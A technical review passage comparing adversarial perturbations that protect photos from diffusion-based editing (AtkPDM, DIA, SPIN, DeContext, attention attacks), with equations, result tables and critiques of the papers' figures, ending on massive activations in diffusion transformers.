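Xue and Chen's explanation relies on the denoiser's training as well as the encoder's amplification of perturbations. In a pixel-space model, the perturbation stays small and is mixed with Gaussian noise, which the denoiser was trained to remove at every strength.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, the photo has 256 × 256 pixels, and the editor has added noise until $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$. A perturbation of 8/255 of the range changes each value by 0.063, which scaling by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ reduces to 0.044. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, which is 16 times the scaled perturbation at any single pixel.

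Across all 196,608 values, though, the perturbation has a length of $0.044 \times \sqrt{196{,}608} \approx 20$. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.71 in the perturbation's direction, so the perturbation moves the input about 28 standard deviations, much further than random noise would. Training on noise teaches the denoiser to ignore random deviations, but it doesn't guarantee a harmless response to a shift that a gradient search has coordinated across all pixels.

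Stable Diffusion's denoiser also learned from noisy inputs, so that training alone can't explain why only the latent models failed. The encoder is the most obvious remaining difference.

### An attack on the middle of the U-Net

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, replied with an attack designed for pixel-space models, AtkPDM. It doesn't try to raise the error of the noise estimate. Instead, it changes the activations in the U-Net's middle block:

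$$\max_{x^{\text{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[W_2\big(U^{\text{mid}}(x_t),\,U^{\text{mid}}(x_t^{\text{adv}})\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\ell} W_2\big(\phi_\ell(x),\,\phi_\ell(x^{\text{adv}})\big) \le \delta.$$

$U^{\text{mid}}$ is the output of the middle block, and $x_t$ and $x_t^{\text{adv}}$ are noisy versions of the original and the altered photo. The constraint keeps the altered photo similar to the original by limiting the difference between their activations $\phi_\ell$ in several layers of VGG16, a classifier. Here $\delta$ is that limit, not a perturbation.

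$W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. Shih and colleagues approximate each set of activations by a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which gives

$$W_2^2 = \|\mu-\mu'\|^2 + \text{tr}\Big(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2\big(\Sigma'^{1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma'^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

FID uses the same formula. The two photos receive separate random noise, so comparing their activations position by position would also measure differences in the noise. Comparing the distributions of their activations reduces this problem.

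The search takes 300 steps. Each step picks a random noise level from the first 500 of 1,000 diffusion timesteps, changes the photo to increase the distance in the middle block, and then corrects the photo until it meets the similarity limit again. A second version, AtkPDM+, changes the photo's latent in the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder, which the model under attack never uses, and decodes the result into the altered photo. This makes the changes look more natural.

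Shih and colleagues tested 30 images on each of three small pixel-space models, one trained to generate churches, one cats and one faces. These models take no prompt, so an "edit" means adding noise to the photo up to step 500 and generating a variation from it. They also tested DeepFloyd IF. In each pair below, the first number is the LPIPS distance between the original and altered photos, and the second is the distance between their edits. A good attack has a low first number and a high second one.

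| Attack | Churches | Cats | Faces | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.73 / 0.17 | 0.65 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.02 | – |
| Diff-Protect | 0.67 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.08 | 0.46 / 0.36 |
| AtkPDM | 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.40 | – |
| AtkPDM+ | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.12 / 0.24 | 0.06 / 0.10 |

AdvDM, which raises the denoiser's training error, and Diff-Protect, which lowers it, both spoiled the photos. But the edits of the attacked and clean photos differed much less than the photos themselves, so the models had removed most of the disturbance. This confirms Xue and Chen's finding for perturbations that are easy to see. With AtkPDM and AtkPDM+, however, the edits differed more than the photos.

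Much of this comes from the choice of objective. On churches, the team also ran the ordinary training-error attack with AtkPDM+'s similarity limit and autoencoder. Both attacks changed the photos by an LPIPS distance of 0.13, but the training-error attack changed the edits by only 0.08, compared with 0.33 for the attack on the middle block. Perturbations computed on the church model also worked on a model trained on bedrooms, changing its edits by 0.29.

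The result is much weaker for DeepFloyd IF, the only large text-to-image model in the test and the only one that Xue and Chen also attacked. AtkPDM+ changed the model's edits by just 0.10. Diff-Protect reached 0.36, but only with perturbations so strong that people would not want to publish the photos.

### Are the budgets comparable?

Xue and Chen cap the change to every pixel, while AtkPDM instead limits the change in a classifier's activations. Under AtkPDM's limit, a smooth shift in colour or a slightly moved edge can change some pixels a lot with little effect on those activations.

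AtkPDM+ probably exceeds a cap of 8/255 per pixel even without the attack's changes, because it decodes the altered photo with Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder. The original Stable Diffusion's autoencoder lowers the PSNR of untouched photos more than changing every pixel by 8/255 would, so it must change some pixels by more than 8/255.

Shih and colleagues' PSNR values don't help convert one budget into the other. They rarely fall below 28 dB, even for image pairs with an SSIM of 0.14. In the module comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a PSNR of 11.8 dB accompanied an SSIM of 0.076, so the values around 28 dB may be wrong.

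The budgets are closer when measured by visibility. In tests with a cap of 8/255, *SPIN* reports LPIPS distances between 0.09 and 0.18 for altered photos, and AtkPDM+ stays between 0.06 and 0.13. The images and resolutions differ, and a limit on VGG16 activations favours a low LPIPS, which is also a distance between a network's activations. Still, the advantage of AtkPDM+ doesn't seem to come from more visible changes.

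The papers don't directly contradict each other, because Xue and Chen show that several known attacks fail under a per-pixel cap, while Shih and colleagues show that an attack with a different objective succeeds on small models under a perceptual limit. Running the attack on the middle block against Guided Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF, with a cap of 8/255, would settle more of the dispute.

### Where the disturbance fades inside the U-Net

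Another way to test the denoiser is to keep a latent model but bypass its encoder. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They ran PGD directly on the latents of portraits, with a budget of 16/255 per latent value, and fine-tuned the model on the altered latents.

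The style of the decoded latents changed unexpectedly, and the fine-tuned model generated pictures in nearly the same style. It had learned the altered pictures correctly, whereas such models break down when the attack also uses the encoder's gradients. Yang and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the vulnerable part.

However, the comparison is biased towards that conclusion. If the encoder can amplify changes tenfold, an attack on the pixels with a budget of 16/255 could shift latent values by up to about 0.63, while the direct attack on the latents could shift them by at most 0.063. The experiment shows that the denoiser tolerates small adversarial shifts in the latents, but it doesn't test shifts as large as those an encoder might produce. The evidence is also limited to example pictures.

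Yang and colleagues then altered 200 images to raise a pixel-space denoiser's training error, using 150 PGD steps and noise levels up to step 100. For each of the 37 blocks in the denoiser's U-Net, they measured the mean squared difference between its outputs for the original and altered images. The difference was small throughout the 18 blocks that shrink the grid and in the middle block. It grew large about halfway through the 18 blocks that enlarge the grid, then shrank before the final output.

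The suggested reason for the late decline is the U-Net's shallow skip connections, which carry activations from the shrinking half directly to blocks of the same resolution in the enlarging half. A block near the output therefore combines activations that have accumulated the disturbance through the whole network with activations from an early layer that have hardly changed.

Suppose the deep input is off by 40%, the shallow one by 2%, and the block gives them equal weight. If the errors add up, the output is off by 21%. Two more blocks of the same kind reduce the error to 11.5% and then to about 7%. The last blocks probably give the shallow inputs a lot of weight, because these inputs also contain the fine detail that the denoiser needs to estimate noise at each pixel.

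Yang and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, and they didn't test it by removing the connections. Part of the peak may also come from scale. They report raw differences, which would be larger in blocks with larger ordinary activations even if the relative disturbance were the same.

Although the middle block barely changed under this attack, it can still be vulnerable to others. AtkPDM succeeds by changing it. This attack raised the training error, whereas AtkPDM searched specifically for photos that change the middle block. AtkPDM also used much noisier inputs, at which the model is still determining the layout of the picture.

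### What later steps repair

A disturbance that gets through the U-Net once still has to survive the remaining denoising steps. Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching*, studied this without an adversary. Flow matching is a variant of diffusion in which the noisy picture is a simple mixture, $x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x$, and $t$ rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished picture). If $D_t$ is the denoiser's estimate of the clean picture, generation follows

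$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = \frac{D_t(x_t) - x_t}{1-t}.$$

This equation also shows when a small disturbance $e$ survives. Suppose adding $e$ to the input changes the denoiser's estimate by $\lambda e$. Between times $s$ and $t$, the disturbance then changes according to

$$e(t) = e(s)\left(\frac{1-t}{1-s}\right)^{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the denoiser removes the disturbance completely from its estimate, and the disturbance shrinks to 10% of its size between $t = 0.5$ and $t = 0.95$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, 32% remains. With $\lambda = 1$, the denoiser keeps the disturbance as part of the picture, and its size doesn't change. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the disturbance more than triples. In a real model, $\lambda$ depends on the disturbance's pattern and changes during generation.

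Gagneux and colleagues tested models that generate small pictures directly in pixels. They added fixed patterns to the denoiser's output during 30% of the generation time, adjusting each pattern to lower the denoiser's PSNR by 10%, and compared the results with pictures generated from the same starting noise. A checkerboard with one-pixel squares had almost no effect on the final picture, because later steps corrected it. Larger squares changed the picture more.

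The effect of a pattern also depended on when the team added it during denoising. Broad patterns, such as a uniform shift in brightness, had the most effect early, when the denoiser determines the overall picture. They often led to a different or washed-out picture but hardly raised the FID. Finer patterns did the most damage late. A checkerboard with 4 × 4 pixel squares greatly raised the FID when added near the end. By then the denoiser bases each pixel on only a few neighbours and removes only faint noise, so it probably leaves such a pattern in the picture.

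These findings suggest why ordinary perturbations fail on pixel-space models. With SDEdit, the perturbation enters at the start of denoising, together with a lot of noise. Much of the perturbation is fine and irregular, and the denoiser has many steps left to remove it. A perturbation that changes the activations of the middle block, which processes the picture on a coarse grid, is more likely to cause a broad change that later steps preserve.

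Observations by Shih and colleagues fit this. In one example, the U-Net's activations for the original and altered photos had a similar structure at step 500 and diverged as denoising continued. In a preliminary test, attacks aimed at steps 400 to 500, where editing begins, worked better than those aimed at less noisy steps.

A denoiser can't be insensitive to everything, because it has to respond to faint hints of a picture in the noise. When Gagneux and colleagues penalised strong responses to small input changes in the middle of generation, the FID on a set of small photos rose from 3.9 to 16.0. The same kind of penalty early in generation raised it only to 6.5.

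### Attacks on whole editing processes

Some editors use inversion instead of adding random noise to the photo. They run the denoising process backwards to find a noise array that would generate the photo, then denoise that array with a new prompt. No fresh noise covers the perturbation, and it can influence every step of both inversion and denoising.

Hong, Son and colleagues (2025), in *DIA*, attacked this process in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Let $I$ be the inversion and $R$ the regeneration of the picture. The two versions of their attack maximise

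$$\|I(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\|_2^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|R(I(x+\delta))-(x+\delta)\|_2^2.$$

DIA-PT increases the total change between the photo's latent and the noise array, while DIA-R increases the error in the regenerated picture. Both compute the gradient one step at a time instead of storing the whole process, which keeps memory use to 6–7 GB.

The perturbations had a budget of 0.05, about 13/255, and the search used 10 inversion steps. The table shows what happened when the editor used more steps. It gives the LPIPS distance from the source in areas that the edit should leave unchanged, averaged over 140 images:

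| Protection | 20 steps | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AdvDM | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| DIA-PT | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| DIA-R | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

More steps weakened every attack. Hong and colleagues explain that each disturbed step then affects the following ones less, so they can repair some of the damage. They computed the DIA perturbations with only 10 steps, so a mismatch in step count may also contribute. Finer steps also make inversion more accurate, which leaves less error for DIA-R to amplify.

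Mismatch can't explain the whole decline. AdvDM doesn't depend on a particular number of editing steps, yet its effect, measured as the increase over unprotected photos, fell by 47% between 20 and 1,000 steps. DIA-PT's effect fell by 51%, but the encoder attack's fell by only 27%. Damage to the latent apparently survives long denoising better than damage that depends on misleading the denoiser.

*SPIN*, from October 2026, tries to avoid such repair by targeting the predicted final latent. Running the whole editor at every search step would be slow, so the method stops early and asks the denoiser for a one-step prediction. For an editor that predicts noise and has the latent $z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t\epsilon$, this prediction is

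$$\tilde z_0 = \frac{z_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{a_t}.$$

The search maximises the angle between this prediction and the final latent of a clean edit. It averages over four random continuations from the same early state, so the perturbation doesn't depend on one path.

With a budget of 8/255, the method disrupted 90% of edits with SD3, a diffusion transformer, and 94% with InstructPix2Pix. Two vision-language models judged whether each edit had failed or was badly degraded. With instructions the search had not used, the rates were 85% and 91%, compared with at most 69% and 85% for earlier methods.

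The one-step prediction contributed most of the gain. On SD3, random perturbations moved the final latent by a cosine distance of 0.06, the one-step prediction raised this to 0.28, and four continuations to 0.31. In a separate test that changed the latent directly during editing, earlier changes had a larger effect on the final picture, as the results on broad patterns suggest.

The comparison only partly supports the idea that later steps weaken attacks on intermediate results. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack also targets the finished image, but it disrupted only 66% of edits with SD3, while AdvDM, which targets errors at single steps, disrupted 84%. An attack's target is evidently not the only factor in its success, and the quality of its gradient may matter as much.

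### How much of the robustness belongs to the denoiser?

Shih and colleagues also tested AtkPDM, the attack on the middle block, on a latent model, which allows a more direct comparison. AtkPDM changed the edits by an LPIPS distance of about 0.40 on pixel-space models for all three kinds of picture, and by 0.72 to 0.78 on the latent model, where its perturbations were slightly less visible. For churches, AdvDM's effect rose from 0.17 on the pixel-space model to 0.71 on the latent one, even though its perturbation was much fainter there. The models and editing settings differ, but the gap is large and agrees with Xue and Chen's results, which indicates that an encoder in front of the denoiser makes attacks much easier.

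The evidence suggests that the denoiser withstands perturbations that aim only to raise its training error, even strong ones, and removes much of what gets through. But AtkPDM can use the denoiser's internal activations to find photos that lead to different pictures. There is still little evidence that large pixel-space models are vulnerable.

Some of the robustness may also come from how these editors use the source photo. Xue and Chen tested pixel-space models with SDEdit, as did Shih and colleagues. SDEdit uses the photo only once, with noise added. SD3 and InstructPix2Pix, as used in *SPIN*, receive the source latent at every step, so a perturbation can return after the denoiser has removed its earlier effects. A pixel-space editor that received the source photo at every step might be easier to attack.

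The second stage of DeepFloyd IF comes closest to such an editor, because it receives a 64 × 64 version of the picture at every step. Xue and Chen attacked only the large version and kept the small one fixed. Shrinking a photo averages away much of a fine perturbation, so attacking the small version might have changed little, but they did not test this.

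## FLUX Kontext: cutting the link between source and output

FLUX.1 Kontext, a diffusion transformer, keeps the source image's tokens in its input at every denoising step, so a perturbation to the source acts throughout editing. The perturbation can protect a portrait without degrading the output, as long as it stops the output's tokens from drawing on the source. The result may then be a clean portrait of someone else.

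### One attention operation for text, target and source

Batifol and colleagues build the denoiser from two kinds of blocks. In the first kind, text and image tokens have separate weights and interact only through attention. The 38 blocks of the second kind come afterwards and use the same weights for all tokens.

In every block, attention runs over one sequence, $[Z_{\text{text}};\,Z_{\text{tgt}};\,Z_{\text{ctx}}]$, which contains the tokens of the prompt, the new picture (the target) and the source photo (the context). For a target token with query $q$, the attention weights $A_{qk}$ over all tokens $k$ sum to 1. If $r_q$ is the total weight on source tokens, the output is

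$$o_q = (1-r_q)\,m_q + r_q\,s_q,$$

where $s_q$ is a weighted average of the source tokens' values and $m_q$ a weighted average of the text and target tokens' values. Any weight that the source loses goes to the prompt and the unfinished picture.

The softmax makes the source's share of attention sensitive to changes in matching scores. Suppose a query gives half its attention to the source, and a perturbation lowers the matching score of every source token by 3. The source's share falls to $e^{-3}/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 5%.

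The photo has more influence in FLUX Kontext's attention than in the cross-attention of a U-Net editor. In FLUX Kontext it supplies keys and values, so a perturbation can change how well the source tokens match any query. In a U-Net's cross-attention it affects only the queries, which may be why attacking that module in 2023 did no better than random noise.

### From a failed attack to a broken link

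In December 2025, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first tried the standard approach on FLUX Kontext. They used PGD to change the source photo $y$ so as to raise the model's training loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(z_t,t,y,c)-(\epsilon-x)\|_2^2, \qquad z_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the target picture, $c$ the prompt and $v_\theta$ the model's estimate of the direction from picture to noise. In this notation $t=1$ is pure noise. The edited portraits had some blur and altered lighting, but the face was still recognisable.

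Shen and colleagues conclude that the model depends too strongly on the source for this loss to break the link. The loss also counts all errors equally, so the search can raise it by changing the lighting without changing the face. The failure doesn't occur with all diffusion transformers, since an attack on the training error disrupted most edits with SD3 in the *SPIN* tests.

The team then deleted, during generation, the attention entries in which a target token supplies the query and a source token supplies the key. In the published example, the source no longer influenced the picture, which depended only on the prompt. Source content could still have reached the target through the text tokens, since text tokens attend to source tokens and target tokens attend to text tokens, but the example suggests that little of it passes this way.

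Someone protecting a photo can't delete attention entries in another person's editor. DeContext, the team's method, therefore looks for a perturbation with a similar effect. It measures the average share of attention that target tokens give to the source,

$$r_{\text{ctx}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i,$$

where each $r_i$ is the source share $r_q$ from above, taken for one target token in one head of one block, and $N$ is the number of such combinations. Heads are attention operations running in parallel within a block. PGD then changes the photo to maximise $1-r_{\text{ctx}}$.

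Because the prompt and starting noise are unknown, each search step uses a random prompt from a pool of 60 instructions, such as "Add a hat to this person", with random noise and a random denoising step. The perturbation accumulates changes that work across many of these combinations.

### Early steps and middle blocks

To find out when the source matters most, Shen and colleagues used the same portrait as source and target and measured how strongly the loss responded to each set of tokens. The loss responded more to the source tokens in the early, noisy steps and more to the target tokens later. This makes sense because the target is almost pure noise at first, so only the source shows what the person looks like. Once the unfinished picture contains a face, the model can continue from that.

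DeContext therefore searches only at steps 980 to 1,000 of 1,000, which also means it doesn't need an example of the finished edit. If step 980 corresponds to $t=0.98$, only 2% of the mixture at that step comes from the target picture, so the method can replace that picture with random noise.

The attention share was highest in what the paper calls the early-to-middle blocks. DeContext attacks roughly the first 25 of the 38 single-stream blocks, which follow 19 double-stream blocks, so "early-to-middle" describes their position among the single-stream blocks rather than in the whole model. Attacking all the double-stream blocks worked worst, leaving a face similarity of 0.52. Attacking the first 25 or so single-stream blocks lowered it to 0.13, and attacking the last 25 or so lowered it to 0.20. These two single-stream groups share about half their blocks, so the comparison doesn't show precisely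 which blocks matter most.

After the attack, the share was low even in blocks that the search had not targeted. Later blocks receive the output of earlier ones, so a disturbance in the middle blocks can change attention in the blocks that follow.

### Results on two editors

Shen and colleagues tested portraits of 50 people from each of two collections, using a budget of 0.1 and 800 search steps. They measured face similarity with ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns each face into a vector. CLIP similarity compares the whole source photo with the edit. BRISQUE estimates from a single picture how distorted it looks, and lower is better. For the prompt "a photo of this person", which was not in the pool, the results were:

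| Portraits | Protection | Face similarity | CLIP similarity | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | None | 0.78 | 0.96 | 15.8 |
| VGGFace2 | Attack on the training loss | 0.60 | 0.76 | 74.2 |
| VGGFace2 | FaceLock | 0.19 | 0.54 | 30.8 |
| VGGFace2 | DeContext | 0.16 | 0.50 | 23.8 |
| CelebA-HQ | None | 0.79 | 0.95 | 14.2 |
| CelebA-HQ | Attack on the training loss | 0.68 | 0.80 | 74.3 |
| CelebA-HQ | FaceLock | 0.51 | 0.73 | 30.0 |
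| CelebA-HQ | DeContext | 0.12 | 0.51 | 20.6 |

FaceLock is a protection for InstructPix2Pix, so its results are not directly comparable with DeContext's. It still came close to DeContext on VGGFace2, and it did better there with the prompt "a dslr portrait of this person", scoring 0.16 against DeContext's 0.23.

The protection varied across four further prompts. Face similarity fell from 0.60 to 0.07 for an angry expression, from 0.60 to 0.14 for glasses, from 0.75 to 0.21 for eye makeup, and from 0.72 to 0.36 for a person looking at a mirror. The pool contains the glasses prompt and close relatives of the angry and makeup prompts, but nothing like the mirror prompt. Protection may therefore be weaker for unfamiliar instructions, although it worked for the plain photo prompt, which was also new.

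The paper's introduction describes the result as a drop of over 70% in "face recognition accuracy". The figure matches the average fall in similarity over these four prompts. Accuracy is a different measure because it depends on the similarity threshold at which a recogniser declares a match. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the average mirror picture would still count as the same person.

DeContext worked about as well on Step1X-Edit, another diffusion transformer for editing. Across four prompts, face similarity fell from 0.57–0.67 to 0.08–0.17. The paper reports an average reduction of more than 80%, but the figures in its table give 79%. The method isn't limited to faces. In a separate test on FLUX Kontext with 50 pictures of objects, a similarity score based mainly on shape fell by 58% on average.

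The perturbation budget of 0.1 is large, about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 13/255 if they run from −1 to 1. The paper doesn't specify the range. Halving the budget left a face similarity of 0.36 on CelebA-HQ, while raising it to 0.15 brought almost no gain. Shen and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible, but their quality scores and survey of 20 people covered the edited pictures, not the protected photos. They leave for future work whether the perturbation transfers to editors with hidden weights.

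DeContext had little effect on one demanding edit, which turned a portrait into a mountain hiking scene with a new pose and a backpack. Shen and colleagues explain that the model already gives the source little attention in such cases, so DeContext has little attention left to remove.

This failure also points to a weakness of the average share as a measure. Suppose the face covers 3% of the new picture, its tokens attend only to the source, and no other tokens attend to the source at all. Then $r_{\text{ctx}}$ is only 0.03, although the whole face comes from the photo. The paper suggests reducing attention only at the sensitive parts of the picture.

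### Attention attacks on U-Net editors

Earlier attention attacks targeted U-Net editors, mainly by changing the cross-attention links between picture and prompt. This mostly changes where in the picture a word takes effect, and the photo still reaches the denoiser.

Lo, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Distraction is All You Need*, introduced Semantic Attack, which protects one chosen thing in the photo, described by a word such as "woman". The method adds up the attention maps for that word across the U-Net and marks the region $M$ where the original photo's map exceeds a threshold. It then searches for an altered photo that minimises

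$$\|\text{Att}(M\odot x_{\text{adv}},\,c_a)\|_1,$$

where $c_a$ represents the chosen word. The gradient is an average over several noise levels, each of which needs only one pass through the denoiser. This uses about half the memory of PhotoGuard's diffusion attack.

With a budget of 0.06 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Semantic Attack raised the LPIPS distance between edits of the protected and original photos to 0.59, compared with 0.41 for each of PhotoGuard's two attacks. On version 2.0, its lead over PhotoGuard's encoder attack was smaller, with distances of 0.60 and 0.58. In examples, Semantic Attack also worked when the editing prompt did not contain the protected word.

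The edits failed in different ways. An inpainter that kept a corgi and redrew its surroundings added a second corgi, apparently because the U-Net no longer linked the existing one to the prompt. With EDICT, an editor that inverts photos exactly, the output kept the source image but lacked the requested change, which is the reverse of DeContext's effect.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits*, add a second direction. Their method finds the region relevant to the prompt with a threshold that adapts to each attention map, then lowers attention inside the region and raises it outside:

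$$L=\|\text{Att}\odot M\|_F^2-\lambda\,\|\text{Att}\odot(1-M)\|_F^2.$$

Another term pushes apart the denoiser's noise estimates for the protected and original photos. Given a prompt to turn the clouds into a storm, the model replaced the sea with grass and removed the boat. Given a prompt to make the grass purple, it turned the whole picture purple.

The team computed each perturbation with one prompt and a budget of 0.03, then tested it with that prompt and with five new ones for each of 200 pictures. The table gives LPIPS distances between edits of the protected and original pictures, first for the original prompt and then for the unseen ones:

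| Editor | Dual attention | Semantic Attack | EditShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.32 / 0.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.62 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.47 |
| HQ-Edit | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.67 |

The dual method kept most of its effect on unseen prompts, but it may depend on the original prompt more than its scores suggest. EditShield attacks the latent and doesn't use a prompt, yet its distances rose on two editors with the new prompts. These prompts apparently produce larger differences for the same perturbation, which probably hides part of the dual method's loss.

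Even EditShield's much fainter perturbations had a large effect on HQ-Edit. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest that this editor is especially vulnerable to protection. It may also be unstable under any small change, which a test with random noise could have revealed.

Most of the dual method's strength comes from its attention terms. On InstructPix2Pix with the original prompts, the attention terms alone gave a distance of 0.482, compared with 0.451 for the noise term alone and 0.486 for the two together.

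In February 2026, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, presented a single perturbation that anyone can add to any photo. Their search compares cross-attention outputs, written $\text{CA}_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, and minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\text{CA}_\ell(x+\delta,c_{\text{tar}})-\text{CA}_\ell(x_{\text{tar}},c_{\text{tar}})\|_2^2-\sum_\ell \|\text{CA}_\ell(x+\delta,c)-\text{CA}_\ell(x,c)\|_2^2.$$

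The first sum pulls the photo's outputs towards those of a target picture $x_{\text{tar}}$, such as a tiger, under the prompt "tiger". The second pushes them away from the photo's own outputs under its caption $c$. The method uses outputs rather than attention maps because a map shows only how much weight each word receives, while the output also contains the content the denoiser adds to the picture.

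Lee and colleagues trained the pattern on 10,000 captioned pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a budget of 10/255. On generated test pictures, it reached an LPIPS distance of 0.61. PhotoGuard's encoder attack reached 0.58 and Semantic Attack reached 0.49, both with a budget of 16/255. Semantic Attack's own paper reported a large advantage over PhotoGuard, but this test did not reproduce it.

The test prompts were not used in training, so every test shows how the pattern handles unfamiliar instructions. Long, detailed prompts lowered the distance to 0.55, below the encoder attack's 0.57. For background edits with prompts that do not name the object, such as "at the beach", the pattern and the encoder attack both reached 0.56. On SD3 the pattern reached only 0.47, about the same as PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, so it weakened when moved from a U-Net to a transformer.

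The same paper compares protections for inpainting, including AdvPaint. AdvPaint pushes the queries in cross-attention, and the queries, keys and values in self-attention, away from those of the original photo, rather than suppressing a chosen word or amplifying attention elsewhere. With the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainter, for which its perturbations were optimised, AdvPaint reached an LPIPS distance of 0.56, against 0.49 for the universal pattern. With a FLUX inpainter, AdvPaint reached 0.45 and the universal pattern 0.49. The comparison gives no separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar prompts, so it does not show whether AdvPaint, which targets no particular word, works equally well on both.

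### A natural picture of the wrong person

DeContext can protect a person even when the edit looks fine, whereas most protections work by spoiling the edit. In the main test, a face detector found a face in every DeContext portrait. The attack on the training loss distorted pictures far more, with a BRISQUE score of 74 against DeContext's 21 on CelebA-HQ, but its pictures still resembled the person, with a face similarity of 0.68 against 0.12. Judging by BRISQUE alone would therefore make the training-loss attack look like the stronger protection.

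DeContext doesn't always produce a natural-looking image of a stranger. With the "dslr portrait" prompt on CelebA-HQ, it raised BRISQUE from 12 to 39, and with the angry prompt from 14 to 33. With the mirror prompt, BRISQUE fell slightly, from 13 to 11.

The universal pattern also weakens the link between the edit and its source. Given a protected photo of a bus, the editor drew an unrelated human figure. Lee and colleagues note that such pictures often look unnatural and resemble what the editor makes from the perturbation alone. The average effect was modest, with CLIP similarity between source and edit falling from 0.74 to 0.67. With DeContext, it fell from 0.95 to 0.51, but the editors and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison.

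### Are off-distribution activations necessary?

The link between source and output can break without unusual activations in the new picture's tokens, because paying little attention to a source is normal for FLUX Kontext. The model also generates pictures from text alone, and it can give even an untouched photo little attention, as in the hiking scene. Its output then depends on the prompt and the unfinished picture, which may be why it still looks natural.

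The source tokens may be very unusual, because their keys have to stop matching the target's queries. But a low attention share $r_q$ limits how much they can change the output. If $r_q=0.02$ and the perturbation raises a source value from 1 to 10, the output changes by $0.02\times 9=0.18$. With a share of 0.5, it would change by 4.5. Cutting the link therefore keeps out most of the strange values that could reach the picture if the link were intact.

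The attacks on U-Net editors are harder to classify. Raising attention to a word in the wrong region may create a combination that was rare in training, even if each attention weight is ordinary. That would be consistent with the collapsed pictures. The universal pattern pulls cross-attention outputs towards those of a normal tiger picture, but its results often look unnatural, so either the match is poor or other activations have become unusual.

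None of these papers tested such explanations by comparing hidden activations with their usual range. Shen and colleagues measured the attention share in each block, the loss's sensitivity at each step, and the finished pictures. Lee and colleagues, and Zhang, Dong and colleagues, showed attention maps and scored the edits. A direct test on FLUX Kontext would run the same prompt and starting noise with the protected photo and then with no photo. If the target tokens had nearly the same activations in both runs, the protected edit would amount to ordinary text-to-image generation.

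## Diffusion transformers: editing hidden activations directly

Anyone who runs a diffusion transformer can overwrite its activations, as researchers did with the units of GANs. Most people who have tried this wanted to understand the generator, sharpen its pictures or control their content, rather than break it. Their results still give some idea of which hidden activations matter and how much they can change before the picture degrades.

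### A few very large channels

Each token in a diffusion transformer carries a list of numbers from block to block, one per channel. A few channels have values far larger than all the others, and researchers call these values massive activations. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, found them in every block and at every position in the picture, always in the same channels:

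| Model | Blocks | Channels per token | Massive channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 24 | 1,536 | 810 |
| SD3.5 | 38 | 2,432 | 676 |
| FLUX.1 | 57 | 3,072 | 154 and 1446 |

(The paper's appendix once gives SD3's channel as 293, but the main text and the table of settings both give 810.)

The explanation involves adaptive layer normalisation, or AdaLN, which adjusts each block to the current noise level. A small network takes the timestep $t$ and a summary $c$ of the prompt and outputs three vectors for block $k$, called $\gamma_k$, $\beta_k$ and $s_k$, with one entry per channel. Leaving out some inner steps, the block then computes

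$$\hat h_k = (1+\gamma_k)\odot\text{LayerNorm}(h_k)+\beta_k, \qquad h_{k+1} = h_k + s_k\odot F_k(\hat h_k).$$

LayerNorm rescales each token's numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $F_k$ is the block's attention and feed-forward computation.

The same $s_k$ applies to every token, so a large entry adds large values to one channel across the whole image. These values accumulate because each block adds its output to its input. Suppose each of SD3's 24 blocks outputs 2 in two channels before scaling, and the scaling factors are 3 and 0.1. Together, the blocks add a total of 144 to the first channel and 4.8 to the second.

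In SD3, the scaling factors peak at channel 810, the same channel as the massive activation. The activation stayed close to 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily during denoising, so Gan and colleagues conclude that the timestep controls its size and the prompt has little effect. The matching peaks explain why the large values recur in the same channel, but not why training produces them.

### Setting the large channels to zero

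Gan and colleagues then set the massive activations to zero after a single block and ran the remaining blocks. In SD3, this changes one channel out of 1,536. The pictures kept their objects, colours and layout but lost texture and small parts such as eyes and hair.

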